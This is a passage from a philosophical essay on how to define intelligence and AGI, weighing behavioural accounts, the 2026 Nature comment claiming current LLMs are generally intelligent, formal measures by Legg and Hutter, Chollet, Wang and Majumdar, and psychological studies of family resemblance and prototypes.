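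McDermott questions the verdict that the table is not intelligent. Suppose that cognitive science produces a program that models a human mind, and that people are willing to call it intelligent. A series of automatic transformations, meant to make the program faster, could turn it into a table of ready-made replies without any team of writers. He argues that people should grant the table whatever intelligence they granted the original program. In his view, the table seems stupid because people attend to the trivial search routine and ignore what it searches. The argument weakens the comparison with a toaster, but it is not conclusive, because many small changes can remove a property even when no single change does, as happens when a man goes bald.

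### Coelho Mollo's four features

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022) characterises intelligence by behaviour alone but does not strictly define it. He wants a notion of intelligence that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers can share. It must not favour one species, one kind of origin or one kind of mechanism. It should stay close to scientific usage and serve a purpose that "cognition" and "rationality" do not already serve.

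Coelho Mollo calls a system intelligent if its behaviour has four features "often enough":

- It is general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances.
- It is flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain.
- It is goal-directed, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has.
- It is adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in the light of the system's past dealings with the world.

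A system needs all four features, though they come in degrees and there is no exact threshold for how often it must show them. A program that only recognises objects in pictures fails because it lacks generality, however well it does on the other three. Because all four are required, this is not a cluster account in Berys Gaut's sense. Coelho Mollo calls the four "an interdefinable cluster of concepts", but this describes how the concepts explain one another. He also denies that he is giving necessary and sufficient conditions, and compares the features to symptoms. His account is probably best described as a vague conjunction that serves as a working test.

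Coelho Mollo would draw the boundary of intelligence where it is useful. He sees little point in calling bacteria slightly intelligent if "cognitive" already describes what they do, though he leaves it to experiments to determine whether they show the four features often enough to count as intelligent.

Block's table would probably pass the test within its hour of conversation. Coelho Mollo accepts this kind of failure, because he expects any working test to go wrong in contrived cases and gives little weight to intuitions about them. Locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person is almost completely paralysed, is a harder case because it is real. If someone were permanently unable to behave, Coelho Mollo would use other evidence, such as whether the person belongs to a type that typically behaves intelligently. That is sensible, but it means we can judge whether something is intelligent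 by what we know about its kind as well as by its own behaviour.

### The *Nature* comment

Chen and colleagues apply a similarly loose standard to existing machines. In their February 2026 comment in *Nature*, they require "sufficient" breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They set no exact threshold and use paradigm cases to decide what is sufficient. They reason that human beings have general intelligence, so a system that compares well enough with individual human beings has it too.

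Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an account for the University of California. The first consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The second tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. They hold that frontier language models have already reached the first two tiers, and that nobody requires more than this of a person. Chen states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

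As Kenny Easwaran points out on Daily Nous, the comment assumes that human beings have general intelligence and sets aside the view that nothing does. Anyone who agrees with Alison Gopnik that there is no such thing as general intelligence will reject human beings as the paradigm case, but will also have to reject the question of whether AGI has arrived.

### Standards that most people would fail

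Some definitions require AGI to do anything that any human being can do. A single system would then need the skills of the best mathematician, the best surgeon and the best novelist, which no person has ever had. People are the paradigm cases of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes them must be wrong. Chen makes the same point to Johnson about the demand that AGI know everything and solve every problem. He thinks this demand confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

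The argument is sound, but it rules out only requirements that most people fail, not those that nearly everyone meets, such as remembering last week's work or learning a job over several months. A machine might beat most professors in examinations and still lack one of those abilities. People interested in dangers or discoveries that ordinary human ability would not produce may also reserve "AGI" for a much higher level, as long as they do not present it as the ordinary human level.

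One contributor to the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that comparing models with people is unfair, because a person with a model's memory, data and computing power would do at least as well. The contributor likens the comparison to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing "we achieved flight". This is a reasonable complaint about efficiency, but having more resources does not by itself make an ability less general.

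### How the behaviour is produced

Tim Maudlin allows that we can infer intelligence from behaviour, but objects to leaving out the other things we know. On Daily Nous, he compares the inference to judging whether something in a grocery store grew on a plant. A quick look is normally enough, but not if the shopper knows that many people have spent a long time making convincing imitations. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because the alien would presumably have evolved. When another reader asked whether good enough output could ever persuade him by itself, he said no, and added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the universe.

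That last remark assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point at issue. The fruit analogy shows only that a model's behaviour is weaker evidence than the same behaviour in a person, and that it makes sense to look inside the model. The best reply to Maudlin accepts both points and looks inside. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 cannot supply the answer to 13 × 12. A contributor to Leiter Reports cites studies of the circuits inside language models and of how models pick up new patterns from a prompt. The results are hard to explain as interpolation between stored examples. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also describes growing evidence that models generalise beyond their training data.

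This evidence shows that models work differently from Block's table, but not that they work like brains. That might be enough for Block, who counts his Martians as intelligent even though they process information very differently from us. Maudlin requires the process to be "appropriately similar" to ours but does not say how similar.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the comparison with people fails because only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models to predict tokens (words or pieces of words), and he thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain. This condition seems too strong, because explaining all human behaviour in terms of neurons would not show that people are unintelligent. Engineers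 can also know how they trained language models without knowing how the trained models solve problems. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, tells Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged".

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they contained people, and sorted new pictures correctly, but few would credit them with abstract reasoning on that basis. More recently, researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

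The news study supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. The models' overconfidence was a difference in behaviour, and a better behavioural test found it. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) argues more generally that Block's conclusion still allows behavioural tests to count as evidence about inner processes, even though some tests could not distinguish his lookup table from a person.

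Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that success on benchmarks has not carried over to the real world. They cite an estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues can answer that profitability is a possible result of general intelligence, not part of what it is. The charge that models are brittle in unfamiliar situations is harder for them to answer, because it concerns generality itself. But the evidence for that brittleness dates from early 2026 or before, months before GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3.

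### Learning

Block's table cannot learn, which might be why it is not intelligent. But learning is not sufficient for intelligence, because a spam filter learns from each message its user marks. Intelligence also does not seem to require constant learning. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, may be unable to retain a new conversation. David Duffy, who compares language models to such patients on Daily Nous, does not think these deficits rule out general intelligence.

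One could revise the condition to require only that the system learned at some time. Language models meet this condition because they learned during training, but critics object that they needed vastly more data than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The example is convincing about skill at chess, but anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills will say that the faster learner is more intelligent. Elisa Freschi, also on Daily Nous, thinks the difference in data points to a difference in process, with the child recognising a pattern and the model depending on the quantity of data.

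### Agency and the Oracle of Delphi

Will Conner suggests on Daily Nous that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues grant that language models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task. They answer that the Oracle of Delphi would still count as intelligent if it gave accurate answers only when asked. Conner considers their argument hasty, and he has a point, because they use the example to assert that goals are unnecessary without answering the reasons for thinking otherwise.

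A contributor to Leiter Reports gives such a reason. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does this, it is the user who has the general intelligence. The contributor also says the Oracle is a poor example, because people believed its answers came from a god with purposes of its own.

The best reply distinguishes pursuing a goal from originating one. Another contributor to Leiter Reports cites evidence that models plan ahead and set their own subgoals, and suggests that companies withhold longer-term independence from them for safety and predictability. Coelho Mollo's account requires only that behaviour suit goals the system plausibly has, so a goal that came from someone else might be enough. Conner could still insist on original goals, but he would have to explain why a person who carried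 out only other people's projects, but did so with great ingenuity, would not be generally intelligent.

A deeper problem with the Oracle as a counterexample is that Chen and colleagues describe it only by its answers, and a large enough version of Block's table could give the same answers. Anyone who thinks the table is unintelligent should therefore want to know how the Oracle works before calling it intelligent.

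### Bodies and the human standard

Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence requires a body. Their examples are an alien who communicates by radio, a brain in a vat, and Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They say it is anthropocentric to demand a body only of AI.

On Daily Nous, Daniel Story finds something "shifty" in this. The comment initially defines AGI by the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those involve movement. When a critic points this out, the authors call the human standard a bias, although they introduced it. Story says the alien on the radio may be intelligent but lacks AGI by their own definition.

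They can reply that humans illustrate how much generality is enough but don't supply a list of tasks that every intelligent thing must perform. Johnson reports their comparison with the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. Nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't do that. This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but only by giving up the starting formula, and they then need another way to say which human abilities matter. Edward Feser (2026) makes this complaint in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, using the example of a stone. Someone who claimed that a stone is intelligent could also say that intelligence need not look human, so there must be some limit on how far an intelligent thing can differ from humans.

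Hawking's case is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that intelligence requires a body. He remained intelligent after losing most movement, but he had grown up with a working body, and a body might be necessary for acquiring intelligence but not for keeping it. Conner adds that the serious versions of the claim require receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, which Hawking did all his life. A robot or an octopus could also do this, so the requirement is not anthropocentric.

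### Understanding

Feser thinks that all these abilities are at best effects of intelligence. He holds that intelligence essentially consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argues that a computer responds only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so it simulates intelligence as a stage magician simulates magic. He compares the *Nature* comment's definition to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite.

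Chemists have a test that separates gold from pyrite, but Feser offers no comparable test for understanding, apart from the claim about how computers work. One of his readers asks how people come to grasp meanings, given that a child learning a language also has only physical signals to go on. An answer would have to show what the child does with those signals that no machine could do.

Chen and colleagues, as quoted on Daily Nous, set a lower bar: a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a position between the two. It holds that current models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, since they generalise systematically and reason in several steps, but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that would support an experiential understanding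 like ours. If so, "understanding" covers at least two conditions, and a critic who says that intelligence requires understanding needs to specify which one.

### When competent judges disagree

The first philosopher to answer the question on Leiter Reports wrote that language models had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier, while the next reply began "No, of course not."

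An intuition about a case is good evidence against a definition when nearly everyone shares it and can properly grasp the case. The intuition about the calculator meets both conditions. The intuition about Block's table meets the first, since McDermott admits that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with it. But nobody can picture 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, so people may be judging something more like a filing cabinet. Even an intuition that meets both conditions shows only how people apply the concept they now have, and scientists may have good reasons to use a different one, as zoologists did with "fish".

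A case that divides competent judges cannot refute either side's definition. Maudlin regards language models as an example of good output without intelligence, and Chen and colleagues regard them as an example of intelligence without a brain, so neither side can use them as a counterexample to the other's definition. The judges can still find out why they disagree. If one of them thinks that models only recombine stored text, research may settle the matter. If they agree about how the models work but still disagree about whether the models are intelligent, they are probably giving different weight to the same features.

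One contributor to Leiter Reports imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people say this isn't a game because it involves no strategy or choices, while others say it is because it's a form of play. The contributor concludes that "human intelligence" is an incoherent term. Another replies that many people regard intelligence as a cluster concept, which is not the same as an incoherent one. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's response to the *Nature* comment, similarly calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related things, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

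A cluster account would predict this kind of disagreement, but the disagreement does not prove the account. Judges can also disagree because one of them is applying a mistaken theory. Feser denies that a chess program has even narrow intelligence because he already holds that computers can only simulate intelligence. Someone who doubts that theory has no independent reason to accept his verdict, so the verdict cannot support the theory.

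## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

Several researchers have tried to define intelligence with a formula, so that people who accept the same formula can settle disputes by calculating instead of relying on intuition. These definitions are more exact than the ordinary word, but they conflict on some of the same cases that competent judges disagree about, and each depends on choices that are not determined by mathematics.

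### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known formula comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed psychologists' definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then translated that statement into mathematics piece by piece.

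An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to learn what to do from the rewards, as a dog learns from a trainer's treats.

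The agent's success in an environment, written V, is its expected total reward there. Which agent does better can depend on how long they run. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time horizon by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then sets the balance between early and late rewards.

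The "wide range" consists of every such environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2<sup>−K</sup>, so each extra bit halves it. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and gives 58 for k = 5.

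The intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is its weighted total over all environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

An agent that acts at random scores low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in nearly all others. A simple program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats them scores higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, a hypothetical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a human would score.

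Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes certain tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The reply seems right, but it doesn't provide a way to test intelligence. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

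### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, with programs one bit and two bits long, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. Agent A earns a reward of 1.0 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so it scores 1/2 × 1.0 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.55. Agent B earns 0.4 and 1.0, so it scores 0.45. Swapping the weights would give B the higher score.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
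|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The agents behave the same way in both calculations. Only the weights differ, and they depend on what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to write the descriptions. A program that is short in one language may be long in another. Here, a one-bit change in the length of each program is enough to reverse the ranking.

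By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine can change K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can always include a translator from the old language to the new. A 100-bit translator hardly matters for a description a million bits long, but the simplest environments carry most of the weight in the formula, and their descriptions are short. A change of ten bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

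In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left", and consider an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with "left" but always gives full reward to any other agent. One can choose a reference machine that puts 99% of the weight on this environment. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable reference machine.

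Leike and Hutter call these contrived reference machines unnatural. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that sensible reference machines would rank people below thermostats. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt, based on how easily machines can simulate one another, failed to produce a stable ranking. Another option is to require that a standard machine can simulate the chosen one with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

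Giving every environment the same weight would not help. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, if the problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorem does not apply to their definition, because its weights are unequal. But this means that one agent can be more intelligent than another under their definition only because the weights are unequal.

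*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even someone who accepts Occam's razor as a guide to truth may doubt that simple environments matter most. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads, even though AIXI would do better than Google's driving system in environments unrelated to driving. The formula gives almost no weight to the one complicated environment that a passenger cares about.

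### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues against measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because developers can raise a program's score on a known task by building in the answers or giving it vast amounts of practice, neither of which makes it better at anything new. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

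If we leave out the averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes this amount, and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant information that is new to the system during training, so repeated data does not lower a fast learner's score. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that one would still have to supply, given the initial system and the simplest program that handles all the training examples. Chollet measures all three by the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula also depends on the choice of reference machine, and nobody can compute it exactly.

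Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5, the fraction is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second, so the first system is twice as intelligent with respect to this task.

The two definitions disagree about Block's lookup table. A table large enough to contain a good action for every situation in a huge range of environments would score highly under Legg and Hutter's definition, and they write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. In Chollet's formula it would score about zero, because the table contained the solutions from the start and no generalisation was needed. He compares a program with built-in answers to the ink and paper of a written proof, since in both cases the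 intelligence was in the process that produced them.

The difference is smaller for systems that learn. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives higher scores to fast learners, since slow ones lose rewards while learning. But unlike Chollet's, it makes no deduction for knowledge that a designer put in.

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's also differ in how they treat agents whose abilities are unlike ours. Chollet argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest, and they can hardly navigate at all in four dimensions. He concludes that researchers must choose a range of tasks before measuring intelligence, and that the value of each task is subjective. A machine that excelled only at four-dimensional mazes would get some credit under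 Legg and Hutter's definition, but none under a version of Chollet's formula that values only tasks relevant to people. Chollet thinks a human frame of reference is necessary because human-relevant tasks are the only ones researchers can now approach and assess. Since he gives a reason, his choice is not objectionably anthropocentric, though someone studying octopuses could reasonably choose other tasks.

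*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence. Experts give good reason for this doubt. Chollet's formula may give a doctor little credit for recognising a rare disease at once, because she already knew most of what she needed. Chollet can answer that she showed her intelligence earlier, when she was learning medicine.

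Combining the two definitions can easily obscure the distinction between them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) adopts Legg and Hutter's formulation "refined" by Chollet's, and defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, "given sufficient time and information". A very inefficient learner could meet this definition if it had unlimited time and information, even though efficiency was Chollet's main point.

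### Wang: adapting with too little

Pei Wang's definition has no formula, but it draws the boundary of intelligence in a different place from the other two. Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", as quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains "insufficient". The system has limited memory and processing time, and it must work in real time and be open, meaning that nobody fixed the content of its tasks before building it.

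AIXI is the clearest case of disagreement. It has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it is not intelligent on Wang's definition because it has unlimited computing power. The giant lookup table also fails Wang's definition, since it never adapts. A spam filter does adapt, but its designers fixed its task in advance. A young child, who knows little and constantly meets new situations, is close to an ideal example. A language model is harder to classify because it can adjust to new information within a conversation while its trained parameters stay the same, and the definition does not specify how long an adaptation has to last.

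Wang also judges adaptation by effort more than by outcome, so an intelligent system can fail. An example from Legg and Hutter helps to explain why. A questioner points to ten-dollar notes in a row, one at a time, asks "Yes or no?", and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will say yes, and the questioner will then shoot him. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter deal with such cases by averaging over many environments, so that good reasoning is usually rewarded. Under Wang's definition, an agent can be intelligent even in an environment where good reasoning is not rewarded.

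Legg and Hutter think that mentioning limited resources in a definition of intelligence is either superfluous or wrong. It is superfluous if every real system has limits. Otherwise it is wrong, because if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

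Wang's definition specifies the conditions under which a system must work, and both the rat and the human work under them. The rat is a good objection to measuring intelligence per gram of brain, which Wang does not propose. The powerful computer is a better objection, but even a very powerful machine would meet Wang's conditions if it were finite and faced tasks for which it had not prepared. The disagreement is sharpest over machines with no limits, which nobody can build.

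### The relativity of AGI

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that AGI is centrally dependent on tasks. In this account, a claim that a system is AGI is incomplete unless it specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and limits on time, computing power and other resources.

The system must then satisfy nine axioms. Five concern generality and require the system to succeed at most tasks drawn from the distribution, become competent at a new task after limited practice, benefit from earlier tasks, handle combinations of tasks it can do separately, and keep working under small disturbances. The other four require it to pursue high-level goals, do better with tools than without, estimate its chances of success accurately, and obey constraints.

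A system must satisfy all nine axioms, so this is a classical definition, and counterexamples are a fair way to test it. One comes from the axiom on tools, which requires that access to tools raise average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, by some fixed margin. If the margin is 0.05, a system that already averages 0.99 without tools cannot pass. The axiom on constraints would exclude a brilliant system that often broke the rules, but breaking rules seems to be a fault in its conduct rather than its intelligence.

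Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be AGI relative to one distribution of tasks and not relative to another. The proof picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. If the pass marks lie between the two levels of performance, the system passes when the distribution contains only the first task and fails when it contains only the second. This argument does not quite cover the axioms on tools and earlier experience, which compare a system with a different version of itself, but the conclusion is surely correct. The argument also shows that, oddly, a chess program satisfies the axiom on breadth if the distribution contains only chess, so the axiom ensures breadth only if whoever chooses the distribution includes a broad range of tasks.

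Majumdar infers that claims of AGI that specify no distribution are "not false but undefined", and that predictions of when AGI will arrive are category errors. This goes too far. Whether something is edible depends on who is eating it, but the claim that a mushroom is edible is still true or false, because everyone knows it means edible for humans. A system might also satisfy the axioms for every distribution anyone had reason to care about, and then the choice would not matter. Majumdar's framework allows for this, since a claim may specify a class of distributions. The theorem is a serious problem only for systems that pass on some reasonable distributions and fail on others.

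According to a second theorem, arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy AGI, but the proof shows this only for systems already at the limit of what the axiom on breadth allows. If the axiom allows a system to fail 10% of tasks and it currently fails 4%, violating the axiom requires moving more than six percentage points of probability from tasks it can do to tasks it cannot. Anything with a pass mark is sensitive to tiny changes at the limit. Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar fault. According to that theorem, a system violates the axiom on disturbances if a permitted disturbance ever causes a significant drop in performance. This is correct only when the axiom allows no failures, because a system with a 1% failure rate still satisfies an axiom that allows 5%.

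### Undecidability and practical tests

Majumdar's paper claims that no computable procedure can certify AGI, based on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that behaviour by reading its code. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "hello". Whether an agent satisfies the nine axioms depends on its behaviour, so Majumdar concludes that no program can decide this for every possible agent.

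This has little bearing on practical tests. A tester examines one system, not every possible system, and observes what it does instead of predicting it from the code. The tester also sets a time limit, so a test of 1,000 tasks with an hour for each ends within 1,000 hours, whatever the code. If the tasks are a random sample from the chosen distribution and the system passes 950 of them, its true success rate is very probably between 93% and 97%. People accept this kind of evidence about medicines and bridges, although it falls short of proof.

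Majumdar also applies the result to AI systems that would improve themselves by checking whether each new version is AGI. The theorem rules out a checking method that is never wrong about any agent, but it doesn't rule out collecting good evidence about a particular successor. Testing on a sample of tasks, however, guarantees nothing about tasks from a different distribution. For testers, this is a much more serious problem than undecidability.

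### Refining the concept

Someone who proposes a formula for intelligence can answer many counterexamples by saying that the formula refines the concept without matching every use of the word, as the zoologists' definition of "fish" did. Chollet wants his definition to be useful for research and does not present it as the "one true" definition. Legg and Hutter observe that a machine with a high score on their measure would be powerful and flexible whether or not anyone called it intelligent. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) goes further and accepts a definition it admits is intuitively flawed, as a base for axioms to be judged by their practical use. Under this definition, a hydrogen atom is not an intelligence, but an ordinary neural network is, because it has parts for input, processing and output.

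This is a good reply to a critic who objects only that nobody would call the lookup table intelligent. It is less convincing when the new concept is too broad to separate the things people wanted to compare. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. A system succeeds if no judge from a chosen set can tell its examples from the originals by more than a small margin. Systems that memorise can qualify, as can systems that never learn. Ng also accepts that a species expresses intelligence when it produces offspring. The definition is precise, but knowing that octopuses and oysters both reproduce does little to help a biologist judge whether an octopus is more intelligent than an oyster.

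A refinement also has to be fruitful. Legg and Hutter's measure has mostly produced theorems about ideal agents. Chollet's paper introduced the first of the ARC tests, whose successor ARC-AGI-3 people now cite in arguments about AGI, so his definition has had more influence on how people evaluate real systems.

Researchers could keep all three definitions by treating success across environments, efficiency in learning, and adaptation with scarce resources as separate concepts. Carnap did the same with "probability", which he decided covered both the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and an event's long-run frequency. Researchers could then ask three clear questions about a system such as Astra, and the answers might differ. People arguing about whether Astra is AGI would still have to decide which answers mattered to them.

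### Choices that remain

Even people who agree on the tasks and their weights have to decide how to combine the results. Legg and Hutter add them up, so success in one environment can make up for failure in another, and no single environment is necessary for a high score. In this respect their measure resembles a cluster concept with exact weights. Someone who cares about reliability might instead judge each agent by its worst result. In the example with two environments, agent A's worst result is 0.2 and agent B's is 0.4, so B now wins whatever the weights are. Majumdar's axioms combine the two approaches by allowing failures on some tasks but not letting strength on one axiom make up for weakness on another.

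Someone must also decide how high a score counts as AGI, because neither Legg and Hutter's formula nor Chollet's contains a threshold. One could set the threshold at the human level, but people differ, and nobody knows what anyone would score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

People can have good reasons for these choices. A company that wants to automate office work can reasonably give office tasks more weight than four-dimensional mazes, and a government worried about cyberattacks can reasonably look at a system's best result instead of its average. Other choices are plainly bad. A reference machine that makes doing nothing almost the most intelligent policy contains no mathematical mistake, but people reject it because they are more certain that doing nothing is not intelligent than they are of any way of weighting environments.

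## Studies of how people use the word intelligence

Philosophers who test a definition against examples usually rely on their own judgement, or that of a few colleagues. Psychologists have asked hundreds of people at a time to make similar judgements, first about ordinary categories such as fruit and furniture, and later about intelligence.

### Scoring family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether everyday categories have the structure that Wittgenstein described for games. They chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each. Furniture, for example, ranged from chairs to telephones. Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half for each. Two judges then deleted plainly false attributes. If students had listed an attribute for one member of a category and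 it was obviously true of another, the judges credited it to that member too.

Each attribute got a weight equal to the number of members that had it, and an item's score was the sum of the weights of its attributes. A vehicle with three attributes, found in 15, 10 and 2 of the 20 vehicles, would score 27. An item therefore scores highly when it has a lot in common with the category as a whole. Closely resembling one other member, which would be enough on the chain account, adds very little to its score.

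Other students had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. Ranking the items by rating gave nearly the same order as ranking them by score. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Yet four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and two had none. Even a shared attribute could be no help in distinguishing the category, since people eat all the fruits but also eat many other things.

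Participants felt sure that the members of a category had many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one that every member had. Rosch and Mervis have a good explanation, which is that people think of the most typical members. The five most typical vehicles, which include cars, buses and trains, shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical, which include horses, blimps and elevators, shared two. Someone who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars and buses, and assumes that the attributes they share are what make something a vehicle. The same could easily happen with "intelligence" if the examples that come to mind are all clever adults.

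Rosch and Mervis could only observe that resemblance and typicality go together in everyday categories, so they also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how many letters the strings shared. People found strings with more family resemblance easier to learn, recognised them faster and rated them as more typical, so overlap probably helps make members of a category seem typical.

### Neisser's prototype of an intelligent person

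The psychologist Ulric Neisser applied this idea to intelligence in *The Concept of Intelligence* (1979). *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) summarises his view that people regard someone as intelligent to the extent that the person resembles a prototype, an imagined typical intelligent person. Two people can resemble the prototype in different ways, one by being quick at mathematics and the other by being a shrewd judge of character. Neisser concluded that they need not share any single inner quality of intelligence, just as chairs have no inner quality of "chairness".

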